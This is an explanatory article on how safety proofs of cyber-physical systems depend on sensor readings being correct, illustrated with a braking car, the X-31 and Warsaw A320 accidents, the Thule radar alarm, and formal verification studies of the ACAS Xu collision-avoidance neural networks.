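# Trusted-sensor assumptions in verified cyber-physical systems

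## What a safety proof assumes about sensors

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and drives physical equipment, such as an aircraft or a car. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have developed ways to prove mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, and engineers have applied them to controllers whose errors can kill people. Every such proof makes assumptions about the world outside the computer, including that sensor readings are correct or off by no more than a known amount. When a probe ices over or somebody feeds a receiver a false signal, that assumption fails, and the machine can cause great harm even though its software runs exactly as the proof describes.

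The machine works in a loop. The world has a state, meaning the true positions, speeds and angles of the things in it. Sensors measure part of that state. The software uses the measurements to compute a state estimate and pick a command, which actuators such as brakes or rudders carry out. That changes the state, and the loop repeats many times a second. The software has no other contact with the world, so if its estimate is wrong, it picks commands based on the wrong state.

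A safety theorem about such a loop has the form "if these assumptions hold, every run is safe", including runs nobody would think to test. The trusted-sensor assumption is the premise that the sensed state equals the true state or differs from it by no more than a stated bound. How visible this assumption is depends on the kind of theorem. An open-loop property concerns a single run of the controller and states that every input in one set produces an output in another. Researchers proved properties of this kind about the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These properties describe only inputs and outputs, not the physical world. Closed-loop verification combines the controller with the equations of motion and proves something about both over time, for example that no collision ever happens. Such a proof has to include the sensor assumption, even if only as an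 unstated premise that the reading is exact.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, 400/10, or 40 m. The software reads the gap every 0.1 s, and the car covers 2 m between readings, so the rule is to brake fully once the measured gap is 42 m or less.

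With exact sensing, the proof is short. Suppose the car starts more than 42 m away. After any reading above 42 m, the car drives 2 m in the next cycle, so it has more than 40 m left at the next reading. The first reading that triggers the brakes therefore arrives with more than 40 m remaining, and the car needs 40 m to stop, so it stops in time. The only condition on the starting distance is that it exceeds 42 m, so the proof covers infinitely many approaches, which no test programme could do.

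If the sensor can overstate the gap by up to 3 m, it may show 43 m when the true gap is 40 m, and the car drives on. At the next reading the true gap is 38 m, the sensor shows at most 41 m, and the car brakes 2 m too late. It hits the lorry at about 4.5 m/s. Raising the threshold to 45 m fixes this, because a reading above 45 m guarantees a true gap above 42 m, so the old proof still holds. The higher threshold can make the car stop earlier than necessary. If the sensor can also understate the gap by 3 m, the car may start braking at a true gap of 48 m and stop 8 m short of where it needed to, which is a nuisance but not dangerous.

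Now suppose the reading sticks at 100 m. No braking threshold helps, because the reading no longer depends on the gap. With any threshold below 100 m, the software never brakes. If the true gap starts at 100 m, the car reaches the lorry five seconds and about fifty identical readings later, still travelling at 20 m/s. A threshold of 100 m or more would trigger the brakes, but it would also trigger them on an empty road, and it would fail if the sensor stuck at 150 m instead.

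None of these cases contradicts the theorem with the 3 m bound. The theorem applies only if the reading never exceeds the true gap by more than 3 m, and in the last case the error grew to 100 m.

### The four-variable model

*Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) gives a notation that shows where such a premise sits. Parnas and Madey wanted engineers to specify a system's requirements as precisely as the load on a beam. Their notation uses four groups of quantities, connected by five relations. Monitored quantities (m) are the things in the world that the system should measure, and controlled quantities (c) are those it should influence. Inputs (i) are the values in the computer's input registers, and outputs (o) are the values the software writes to its output registers. Each quantity is a function of time, so m stands for a whole history of the gap rather than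 one number.

| Relation | Connects | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| NAT (nature) | m and c, as physics allows | the gap closes at 20 m/s until the brakes bite |
| REQ (requirements) | m and c, as the system should keep them | braking starts early enough to stop short of the lorry |
| IN | m and i | the reading is at most 3 m above the true gap |
| SOF (software) | i and o | command "brake" when the reading is 45 m or less |
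| OUT | o and c | a brake command yields 5 m/s² |

IN is a relation rather than a function because measurement is imprecise: one true gap is compatible with many readings. The software is acceptable if, for all histories m, i, o and c,

IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c) together imply REQ(m, c).

Software verification concerns SOF, whereas the trusted-sensor assumption is IN, which the programmer gets from someone else. In Parnas and Madey's scheme, the requirements document describes NAT, REQ, IN and OUT, and the software designers then determine SOF and check the implication. The software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) makes the same division in *The meaning of requirements*, where a good specification gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without any further knowledge of its environment. This is convenient, but it also means that a programmer can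 work faultlessly from a false description of a sensor.

The formula is an implication, so when IN is false it is true whether or not its conclusion holds, and we can infer nothing about the conclusion from it. Parnas and Madey openly accept that if IN, OUT or NAT does not hold, any software behaviour counts as acceptable. With the reading stuck at 100 m, a program that accelerates into the lorry meets the specification as well as one that coasts. They reason that a device must be broken when one of these conditions fails, and that software cannot be held to the system's requirements with a broken device. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it does little to protect the people in the car.

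They offer a partial remedy, which they call "fail-soft" specification. The engineer writes a second version of the formula with a weaker IN that allows for the broken device and a weaker REQ, and the software must satisfy both versions. In the car, the weaker IN might allow the sensor to freeze at its last reading. Over five cycles the true gap shrinks by 10 m, and an error of 3 m either way can hide at most 6 m of that. A reading that has not moved for half a second while the wheels turn at full speed therefore means the sensor has failed, so the software can brake. By then the car may have only 32 m left, so the weaker REQ would have to permit an impact at just under 9 m/s. Moving the normal threshold out to 53 m would let the car stop in time.

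A check like this is a simple runtime monitor, software that tests during operation whether the readings still fit the model a proof relied on. The monitor itself assumes that the wheel-speed sensor is accurate.

### How readings go wrong

Bounded noise, meaning error that never exceeds a known limit, is the departure from perfect sensing that proofs handle well. The designer finds the limit, widens the margins and proves the theorem again, as with the 45 m threshold. The new proof assumes that the limit is correct, so the limit has to be checked by measurement.

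A sensor fault is behaviour outside the sensor's specification, such as a constant offset, a frozen value or spikes. A single fault can be enough to bring down an aircraft. On 19 January 1995 an X-31 research jet went out of control and crashed near Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the pilot parachuted out with serious injuries. Ice had formed on an unheated airspeed probe, which then fed incorrect data to the flight computers, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Build-Up of Ice Blamed in Test Flight Crash of X-31 Jet* (1995). Peter Ladkin's *Wondering about Mishaps with Computer-Based Flight Control* (1996) describes engineers' argument over whether this was a software bug. One engineer pointed out that the flight computer was never meant to detect such a failure, so it had done what it was designed to do. NASA's Mary Shafer added that leaving out the probe heating had been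 an explicit decision, and that nobody had modified the control system to compensate. Ice on the same kind of probe is an ordinary event in a light aircraft, as Ladkin, who flew a small Piper, remarked, but the X-31's flight computers used the probe's data to control the aircraft.

Designers usually protect against a single sensor fault by fitting several sensors and taking a vote among their readings. If three gap sensors in the car show 42, 43 and 100 m, software that takes the middle value gets 43 and brakes close to the right moment. In a common-cause failure, one cause, such as ice, makes several redundant sensors fail together. If the readings are then 42, 100 and 100 m, the middle value is 100, and the software uses the wrong distance. Calculations that show a large benefit from redundancy assume that the sensors fail independently. Under that assumption, if each sensor fails on one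 flight in a thousand, at least two of the three fail together on about three flights in a million. If a single patch of icy air causes most of the failures, that figure rises towards one in a thousand.

Spoofing means deliberately feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. No component has failed, so failure rates don't predict how often it will happen. The attacker also chooses the error, and can choose one that a known check will let through.

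The last kind is the easiest to overlook because the sensor reading is correct but its interpretation is wrong. Often a system cannot measure the quantity that matters and, as Parnas and Madey note, must measure related ones instead. An airliner has no switch that detects that it has landed, so the Airbus A320's software inferred this from readings from the landing gear. That inference failed in Warsaw on 14 September 1993.

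Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt approached Warsaw in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airfield. The crew had added 20 knots to the approach speed because of windshear warnings. To stop, an A320 relies partly on thrust reversers and on ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift. Both would be dangerous in flight, so the software blocked them until the aircraft met its test for being on the ground. According to the official investigation, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing gear, or both sets of main wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed. The crew could not override either condition.

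The pilot had banked slightly against a crosswind, and the right gear touched 770 m down a 2,800 m runway. The aircraft was still fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight. The spoilers and reversers deployed only when the left gear registered contact, nine seconds later at 1,525 m. The wheel brakes, which needed the wheels to be spinning, took about four seconds more on the flooded surface. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment 90 m beyond its end. Of the 70 people on board, one of the pilots and a passenger died.

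In the terms of the four-variable model, the monitored quantity was whether the aircraft had landed, the inputs were shock-absorber and wheel signals, and IN was the assumption that the signals and the landing go together, as they usually do. In Warsaw the left shock absorber really was uncompressed, and the logic responded as designed. The braking logic does not explain the whole accident. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they could still have broken off the landing, and listed the design features among the factors that affected their actions. Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, later calculated that lift at those speeds made it impossible to compress the switches, and that the aircraft would probably have overrun even if its tyres had not aquaplaned, according to Ladkin's summary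 of the analysis. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a web page by Ladkin's research group RVS in Bielefeld, reports that a later formal causal study found fundamental factors in the body of the official report that were missing from its list of causes.

The Warsaw accident also casts doubt on Parnas and Madey's remark that a device must be broken when the relations describing the devices fail. The weather made the relation IN false even though no device was broken.

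### The Moon over Thule

The best-known statement of the general problem, Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), starts from a similar case. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a large force of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted it because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising Moon, which its designers had not allowed for. Smith told the story at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The system's software had not been proved correct, and he asked whether such a proof would have prevented the alarm.

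Smith argued that designers build a computer system on a model of the world that includes some features and leaves out the rest. Using that model, they write a specification of what the system should do and a program for how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that anything obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Since both are formal descriptions that people wrote, Smith wanted to call the result "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". In his example, a program must split a number into two factors. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the answer is useless because whoever wrote the specification forgot to exclude 1.

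That mistake shows up as soon as somebody runs the program. The Moon is a harder case because it was missing from the model itself, so it would also have been missing from the specification, the program and the proof. Smith pictured the computer, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Logic supplies a theory of how the computer relates to the model, but he wrote that there was no theory of how the model relates to the world. Simulation does not supply one, since a simulator is built from the same model. The trusted-sensor assumption is entirely about how the model relates to the world, so the proof does not establish it.

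Eleven years later, Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, criticized the argument as far too sweeping. If designers could reach the world only through a model, he objected, they could never compare the two, and would have no grounds for calling it a model of anything. So they must have some direct access to the world, and can sometimes write a specification about the world itself. He added that a description can leave out details and still be true, as "my jacket is red" is true whether or not one mentions the buttons. And for some programs, such as one that computes a greatest common divisor, the requirement is pure mathematics, so a proof can show that the program meets it.

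Ladkin's argument is persuasive against Smith's universal claim, but it does little to justify trusting sensors. The designer may well have direct access to roads and moons, but the running software has only its input registers. Ladkin lists the early-warning system among the cases where nobody can establish precisely that the system does what its users intend, and he agrees that requirements are the weak point.

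He also proposes a way to protect a proof from broken equipment. If the software should guarantee some condition P, the specification can read "either the hardware has failed or P". If P turns out false, a hardware engineer should investigate rather than the programmers. This works for the X-31, where a probe had iced up, but it doesn't cover working sensors that mislead. At Thule, the radar was working and there were no missiles, so both halves of the "either/or" were false. Proving that specification would have required a further premise, that only missiles return such echoes, which is false because the Moon returns them too. The specification fails in the same way for Warsaw and for any system under a spoofing attack.

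Aircraft accidents also point to weaknesses in the work that comes before verification. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of a system like an autopilot into eight steps. The first is to describe the environment, including the sensors, their failure modes and how often they fail. A later step, requirements validation, checks whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Verification, where a formal proof would go, comes after that. The paper states that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry verifies mostly through code reviews, static analysis and testing and uses very little formal proof. It traces all the failures to requirements validation and the steps that feed it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both worked on the assurance of critical systems for decades, present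 this as a summary of long experience and do not list the accidents. Their one example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers had not dealt with the likelihood and the hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

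## The ACAS Xu networks: proofs that take exact inputs

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and gives them instructions for avoiding a collision. ACAS X is a newer system for the same job, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu evaluates the encounter between its own aircraft and one other, called the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second.

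The designers computed the advisories in advance by dynamic programming, which starts from the possible endings of an encounter and finds the best action at each earlier step, and stored the results in a table. The first tables would have taken hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023). A coarser version still took over 2 GB, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Together the networks need less than 3 MB, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

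Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two select one of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values. The selected network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six layers of 50 units, and returns a score for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

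These networks come from an early prototype. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the standards group RTCA SC-147 developed ACAS Xu around lookup tables and that the networks are an alternative design. Proofs and counterexamples for the networks therefore don't carry over to the standardised system. According to the same paper, the system computes the inputs from signals from a transponder and sensors such as air-to-air radar, infrared sensors and cameras. The proofs below start after that step and treat its results as exact.

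### Ten properties of the networks

Katz and colleagues wrote a solver, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties of the networks. Each describes sensible behaviour in some region of the inputs. If the intruder is far away, for example, the advisory should be clear of conflict, and if it is near and approaching from the left, the advisory should be a strong right turn. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and coming closer:

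| Input | Bound in property 3 |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Bearing of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
| Intruder's relative heading | at least 3.10 radians, within 2.4 degrees of head-on |
| Own speed | at least 980 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 ft/s |

For every input within these bounds, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score, so the advisory must be a turn. The property applies to all of the 45 networks except the three for encounters in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft have about a minute or more before they lose vertical separation.

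Reluplex checks the property by searching for a violation, meaning an input within the bounds for which clear of conflict does score lowest. If no such input exists, the property holds. Each of the network's 300 units computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which sums are positive, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can determine whether a violation exists. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try.

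A small network shows how splitting into cases works. It has one unit that receives x and another that receives −x, and it adds their outputs. The sum never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1, and checking two cases proves it. If x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. In general, two units can have four combinations of on and off, but two cases are enough here because the sign of x determines the state of both units.

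Reluplex uses the same effect and also delays splitting as long as possible. It treats each unit's sum and output as separate variables, allows them to be inconsistent at first, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, they didn't need to split on the rest. Reluplex proved Property 3 for all 42 networks, using 52,080 splits and nearly eight hours of computing in total.

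Five other properties also held wherever Katz and colleagues tested them. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7 and on four of the networks for property 1. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Property 8 failed because of a real fault, in which a network contradicted the table it was supposed to reproduce. There is a small reservation about these results, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and, although it tracked the rounding errors, could not guarantee that they never affected an answer.

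Katz and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to addressing sensor error. For five arbitrary encounters, they checked whether a small change to the inputs could alter the advisory. In three of them, no change up to the largest size they tried could alter it. In the other two, a change of half that size was enough. Each result covers only one encounter and inputs close to it, so these results don't show how the networks respond to bad readings in general.

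Verifiers have since improved, and checking the ten properties is now routine. The ACAS Xu benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026, an annual competition for such tools, had 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Three of the 13 tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN, solved all 186, including the property on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Verifiers can still have bugs, and three other tools lost points on this benchmark for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

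Even if the networks satisfied all of these properties, that would not show that the aircraft avoid collisions. Two aircraft at the same altitude that meet the bounds of property 3 approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by less than 30 ft, but the aircraft must stay 500 ft apart to be safe. A network can therefore satisfy property 3 by first advising a turn at this point, when it is too late to keep the aircraft safely apart. Ruling out such a network requires a closed-loop proof, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

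### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply that proof. They wanted to show that no encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, which means that the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally with vertical separation lost. They made five idealising assumptions:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
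- The aircraft itself also keeps a constant speed, and its turn command can change once a second.
- Turns happen at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees a second.
- The sensors have no noise.
- The aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

Bak and Tran admit that many of these assumptions are fairly strong, since a real system has to cope with manoeuvring intruders, delays and noisy sensors, but they argue that the system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. A proof under these assumptions would cover only ideal aircraft, but a collision would be strong evidence against the networks, because no sensor error or delay could have caused it. Earlier simulations with noise had also produced collisions, at a rate of about one in 10,000, but it was unclear whether the noise or the controller caused them.

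Bak and Tran changed the networks' inputs instead of analysing their internals. Before each run, an extra step rounds the positions to a 500 ft grid, the speeds to steps of 100 ft/s and the heading to steps of 1.5 degrees. For a given previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, all encounters within one cell of this grid then receive the same advisory, so running the network once per cell is enough. The rounding affects only the controller's input, so the aircraft in the model still move exactly.

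The search then runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. Four squares of position, 11 bands of own speed, 12 bands of intruder speed, 240 headings, five previous advisories and two vertical cases give 1,267,200 sets.
2. For one set, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, given the turn they were making.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell that this earlier set touches, and keep the cells where they really do advise that turn.
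4. Repeat from the cells that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to this collision. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid the collision, make the grid finer and search again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying these cases with the original networks also produced collisions. In one case, the aircraft flies at 114 ft/s while an intruder comes up from behind at 1,100 ft/s. The aircraft has already cleared the intruder's path, and the two would pass more than 4,000 ft apart if both flew straight on (calculated from the starting positions that Bak and Tran list). But the system advises a weak right turn when the intruder is still about 54,500 ft away,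 and keeps the aircraft turning right for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, until the two are about 250 ft apart.

Even exact inputs can cause trouble because of how they are represented. Bearings run from −180 to 180 degrees, so the value jumps from one end of the scale to the other when an intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. In a 159-second encounter that led to another collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at this jump, shortly before the aircraft collided. Bak and Tran think the jump is the likely cause.

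Random simulation also finds collisions, but it misses the more surprising ones. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran's simulations produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. In 150 million such encounters, no collision occurred with the aircraft running ACAS Xu flying faster than 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

Since most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe for this range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The result does not extend much below 1,000 ft/s, because they found that a collision could occur at 964 ft/s with the original networks.

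The proof covers only the rounded system. Within a cell, the original networks may give a different advisory from the one they give at its centre, and Bak and Tran say the result does not show that those networks are safe. A manufacturer could close this gap by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, which Bak and Tran suggest could be attractive for certification. Rounding, like sensor error, feeds the networks a slightly wrong position, but it is no substitute for an analysis of sensor error because the rounding error at any given position is always the same, while a noisy sensor could err in any direction.

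Another gap is that the proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,400 ft/s, two aircraft cross a danger zone 1,000 ft wide in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. Clavière and colleagues followed the motion continuously, but only for encounters of at most 20 seconds, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude. Their model also gives the controller the exact state at each step.

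### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers 20 seconds, or even several minutes, is not enough for every machine. An adaptive cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out. Differential dynamic logic, the method they built on in 2024, is a logic for programs that combine computing steps with differential equations. A safety theorem in it has this form:

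start → [(controller; motion)*] safe

The formula means that if the starting condition holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the machine then moves. The star stands for this repetition. The usual way to prove such a theorem is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every round and implies safety. The braking car also had an invariant. With exact sensing, more than 40 m remain at every reading up to the one that triggers the brakes.

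This logic is not suited to reasoning about hundreds of network units, so Teuber and colleagues split the proof into two parts. They begin with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state without choosing among them. Someone must first prove in the logic that every controller obeying the envelope is safe. For collision avoidance, they used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe in earlier work, which also showed that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe. They then use the envelope to check whether the network chooses an allowed action in every state that satisfies the invariant. If it does, the envelope's safety guarantee applies to the network, with no time limit.

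That question concerns an open-loop property, because it is about a single run of the network. Open-loop properties can therefore establish collision avoidance if they come from a closed-loop proof. The ten properties in Reluplex came from expectations about how a sensible system behaves, and nobody had shown that together they were enough to establish collision avoidance.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to different collision-avoidance networks, called VCAS, which advise pilots to climb or descend. They considered intruders in level flight and eight possible previous advisories. After "do not climb" and "do not descend", the networks were safe for unlimited time, provided that the encounter started within the invariant. After each of the other six, they were unsafe, with between about 5,000 and 49,000 separate regions of dangerous inputs. In one example, the network advises a climb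 of at least 1,500 ft a minute and then a descent of at least the same rate, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The safety results leave out clear-of-conflict advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found failures even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

The theorem also assumes that the network receives the true state as input. In the example Teuber and colleagues use to explain the method, one car follows another, and the program representing the network reads the actual gap and relative speed. The model has no separate variable for sensor readings. The test they derive from a control envelope also uses the model's current state values to decide whether an action is allowed. Another of their case studies includes uncertainty from wind pushing a Zeppelin, but the measurements are still exact.

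Differential dynamic logic could describe an imperfect sensor. A program in it can choose an arbitrary value and then test whether that value is within, say, 3 m of the true gap. The network would read this value instead of the true gap, and the envelope would have to allow only actions that are safe for every true gap consistent with the reading.

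## The ACAS Xu networks when range and bearing are uncertain

ACAS X, the system whose tables the networks imitate, has its own way of dealing with imperfect sensors. Collision-avoidance equipment detects other aircraft mainly by sending radio signals to their transponders, which reply automatically, and it calculates distance from the time the reply takes. The reply also gives the intruder's altitude, rounded to fixed steps. Bearing is harder to obtain. The equipment has to infer it from differences in the signal's strength and phase, and the resulting errors tend to persist from one reading to the next (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through ADS-B, but collision-avoidance equipment must check these broadcasts against transponder replies before relying on them.

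A surveillance and tracking module turns these reports into an estimate of the state. For each kind of sensor, it runs a filter that combines successive measurements into a track. It then identifies which tracks belong to the same aircraft and keeps the data from the best source. The older TCAS uses a single best estimate from its tracker, whereas ACAS X uses a set of possible states, each weighted by its probability. For each advisory, ACAS X looks up the score in every one of these states and takes the weighted average. It issues the advisory with the best average. The designers compute the score table as if the state will always be known exactly, so only this averaging accounts for sensor uncertainty.

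The networks in the proofs, by contrast, receive one exact state. An engineer could run such a network on every possible state and average the results, but the proofs would not carry over. Property 3, for example, requires a turn whenever an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Suppose the tracker cannot tell whether the intruder is slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and the network gives the following invented scores, of which the lowest wins:

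| Advisory | Intruder slightly left (weight 50%) | Intruder slightly right (weight 50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Strong left | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Strong right | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The network advises a turn in both positions, as property 3 requires, yet the average favours no turn. Waiting a second for a better estimate may sometimes be sensible, but a proof about individual states cannot establish whether the system will wait.

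For a single reading, the ten properties tolerate some error. If the intruder is straight ahead and only the bearing is wrong, by less than 3.4 degrees, the reading still falls within the bounds of property 3, so the network must still advise a turn. But the property does not specify the direction. One reading could produce a strong left turn and the next a strong right turn, which would keep the aircraft close to its original path.

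### Enlarging the cells by 5%

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried to include sensor error in a closed-loop proof. They used HorizontalCAS, an open-source system of 40 small networks that they based on early versions of ACAS Xu. The aircraft always flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. With exact sensing, the method works like this:

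1. Divide the possible encounters into 74.1 million cells, each covering a small range of positions and one degree of heading.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the networks could give anywhere in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.
3. Assume that the system may give any of those advisories at any point in the cell. Calculate where the intruder could be a second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
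4. Repeat from the marked cells. If the set of marked cells stops changing and never includes a near mid-air collision, no such collision can happen.

The set stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation, and the method proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart, about twice the required distance. The proof has no time limit, but it assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate. The proof failed when turn rates could differ slightly from the advised ones, until Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to issue advisories more often.

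To add sensor error, they changed only the second step, extending each cell outwards by 5% of the distance to the intruder before looking for possible advisories. If the intruder is 10,000 ft away, the position given to the networks may be off by up to 500 ft both along the aircraft's direction of flight and across it. For an intruder straight ahead, the sideways error amounts to a bearing error of about 3 degrees. The motion in the third step still starts from the true cell.

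The verifier took about a hundred times longer on the enlarged cells, which would mean more than 20,000 hours of processor time. The proof then failed because, in many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory had been. In the model, the system could therefore keep reversing its advice until the aircraft came too close.

This does not show that a real aircraft would collide, because the marked cells can include situations that no real encounter would reach. The method lets the system give any advisory found in a cell at every point of that cell, and it rounds the intruder's possible positions up to whole cells every second. Julian and Kochenderfer had the same problem with exact sensing when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the intruder in the model could gradually get closer than a real one could. The reversals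 are also a worst case, since they would need an error that keeps changing in just the wrong way. The 5% bound allows such an error, but real bearing errors tend to persist.

Julian and Kochenderfer think that penalising or blocking repeated reversals would solve the problem. They tested this on VerticalCAS, their system for climbs and descents, where the reversals came from pilots reacting up to three seconds late. Blocking the second reversal made the system provably safe again. They report no such test for sensor error, although the paper's introduction lists it among the uncertainties under which the method can prove a system safe.

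A similar proof for small unmanned aircraft shows that a result can be inconclusive simply because the analysis used too few cells. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the same method to networks trained on a prototype called ACAS sXu. They could not prove safety with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million cells and the same networks, they proved that the aircraft stay 1,000 ft apart.

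Irfan and colleagues also tested how often the networks depart from the table's advice. They sampled blocks of encounters for which the table gives a single advisory, and measured the share of each block's volume in which the network gave that advisory. The share was 99.66% for the median network but only 67.03% for the worst. The regions where a network disagreed with the table did not lead to collisions in the closed-loop proof. However, that proof assumed the networks receive the exact state, so a network's input could fall in one of these regions only if the aircraft was actually there. With sensor error, false readings could repeatedly put the input in such a region, and the proof does not cover that case.

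### The smallest error that causes a collision

Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the size of the error and asked whether a collision was possible. A later algorithm starts from a collision and looks for the smallest error that could have caused it. In its model, the network sees the true state plus an error at every step:

next state = motion(state, advisory(state + error))

The algorithm expresses the error in each input as a percentage of that input's full range. The noise level of a path is the largest such error in any input at any step, so a noise level of 1% allows a bearing error of up to 3.6 degrees at every step.

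For ACAS Xu, the algorithm builds a tree backwards from one collision state. Each branch represents an advisory that the aircraft might have been following a second earlier. Some branches need no error because the network would have given that advisory anyway. For the others, a verifier uses binary search to find the smallest error that would have made the network give the advisory, accurate to 0.01% of the range. The search always extends the branch that needs the least error. It stops when it reaches a safe start, defined as two clear-of-conflict advisories in a row.

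A theorem guarantees that no path from a safe start to that collision needs less noise than the one the search returns. If such a path existed, every step on it would need a smaller error than the worst step on the returned path. The search always takes the branch with the least error first, so it would have followed the better path all the way to the collision and stopped there before taking that worst step. If the search is stopped early, the noise level it has reached is still a lower bound on the noise needed to reach that collision.

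A proven minimum matters because unsuccessful attacks can make a controller look more robust than it is. On a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the smallest harmful errors that two earlier methods found were 13.2% and 14.7%, while the tree search found one of 1.6%.

For the ACAS Xu networks, the designers ran the search on collision states at different points and headings on a 500 ft circle around the intruder. They kept both speeds fixed and allowed errors only in the measured position and heading. The smallest noise that led to any of these collisions was about 0.63%, or 2.3 degrees for an angle. With noise below 1%, none of the sampled collisions could begin with one aircraft chasing the other.

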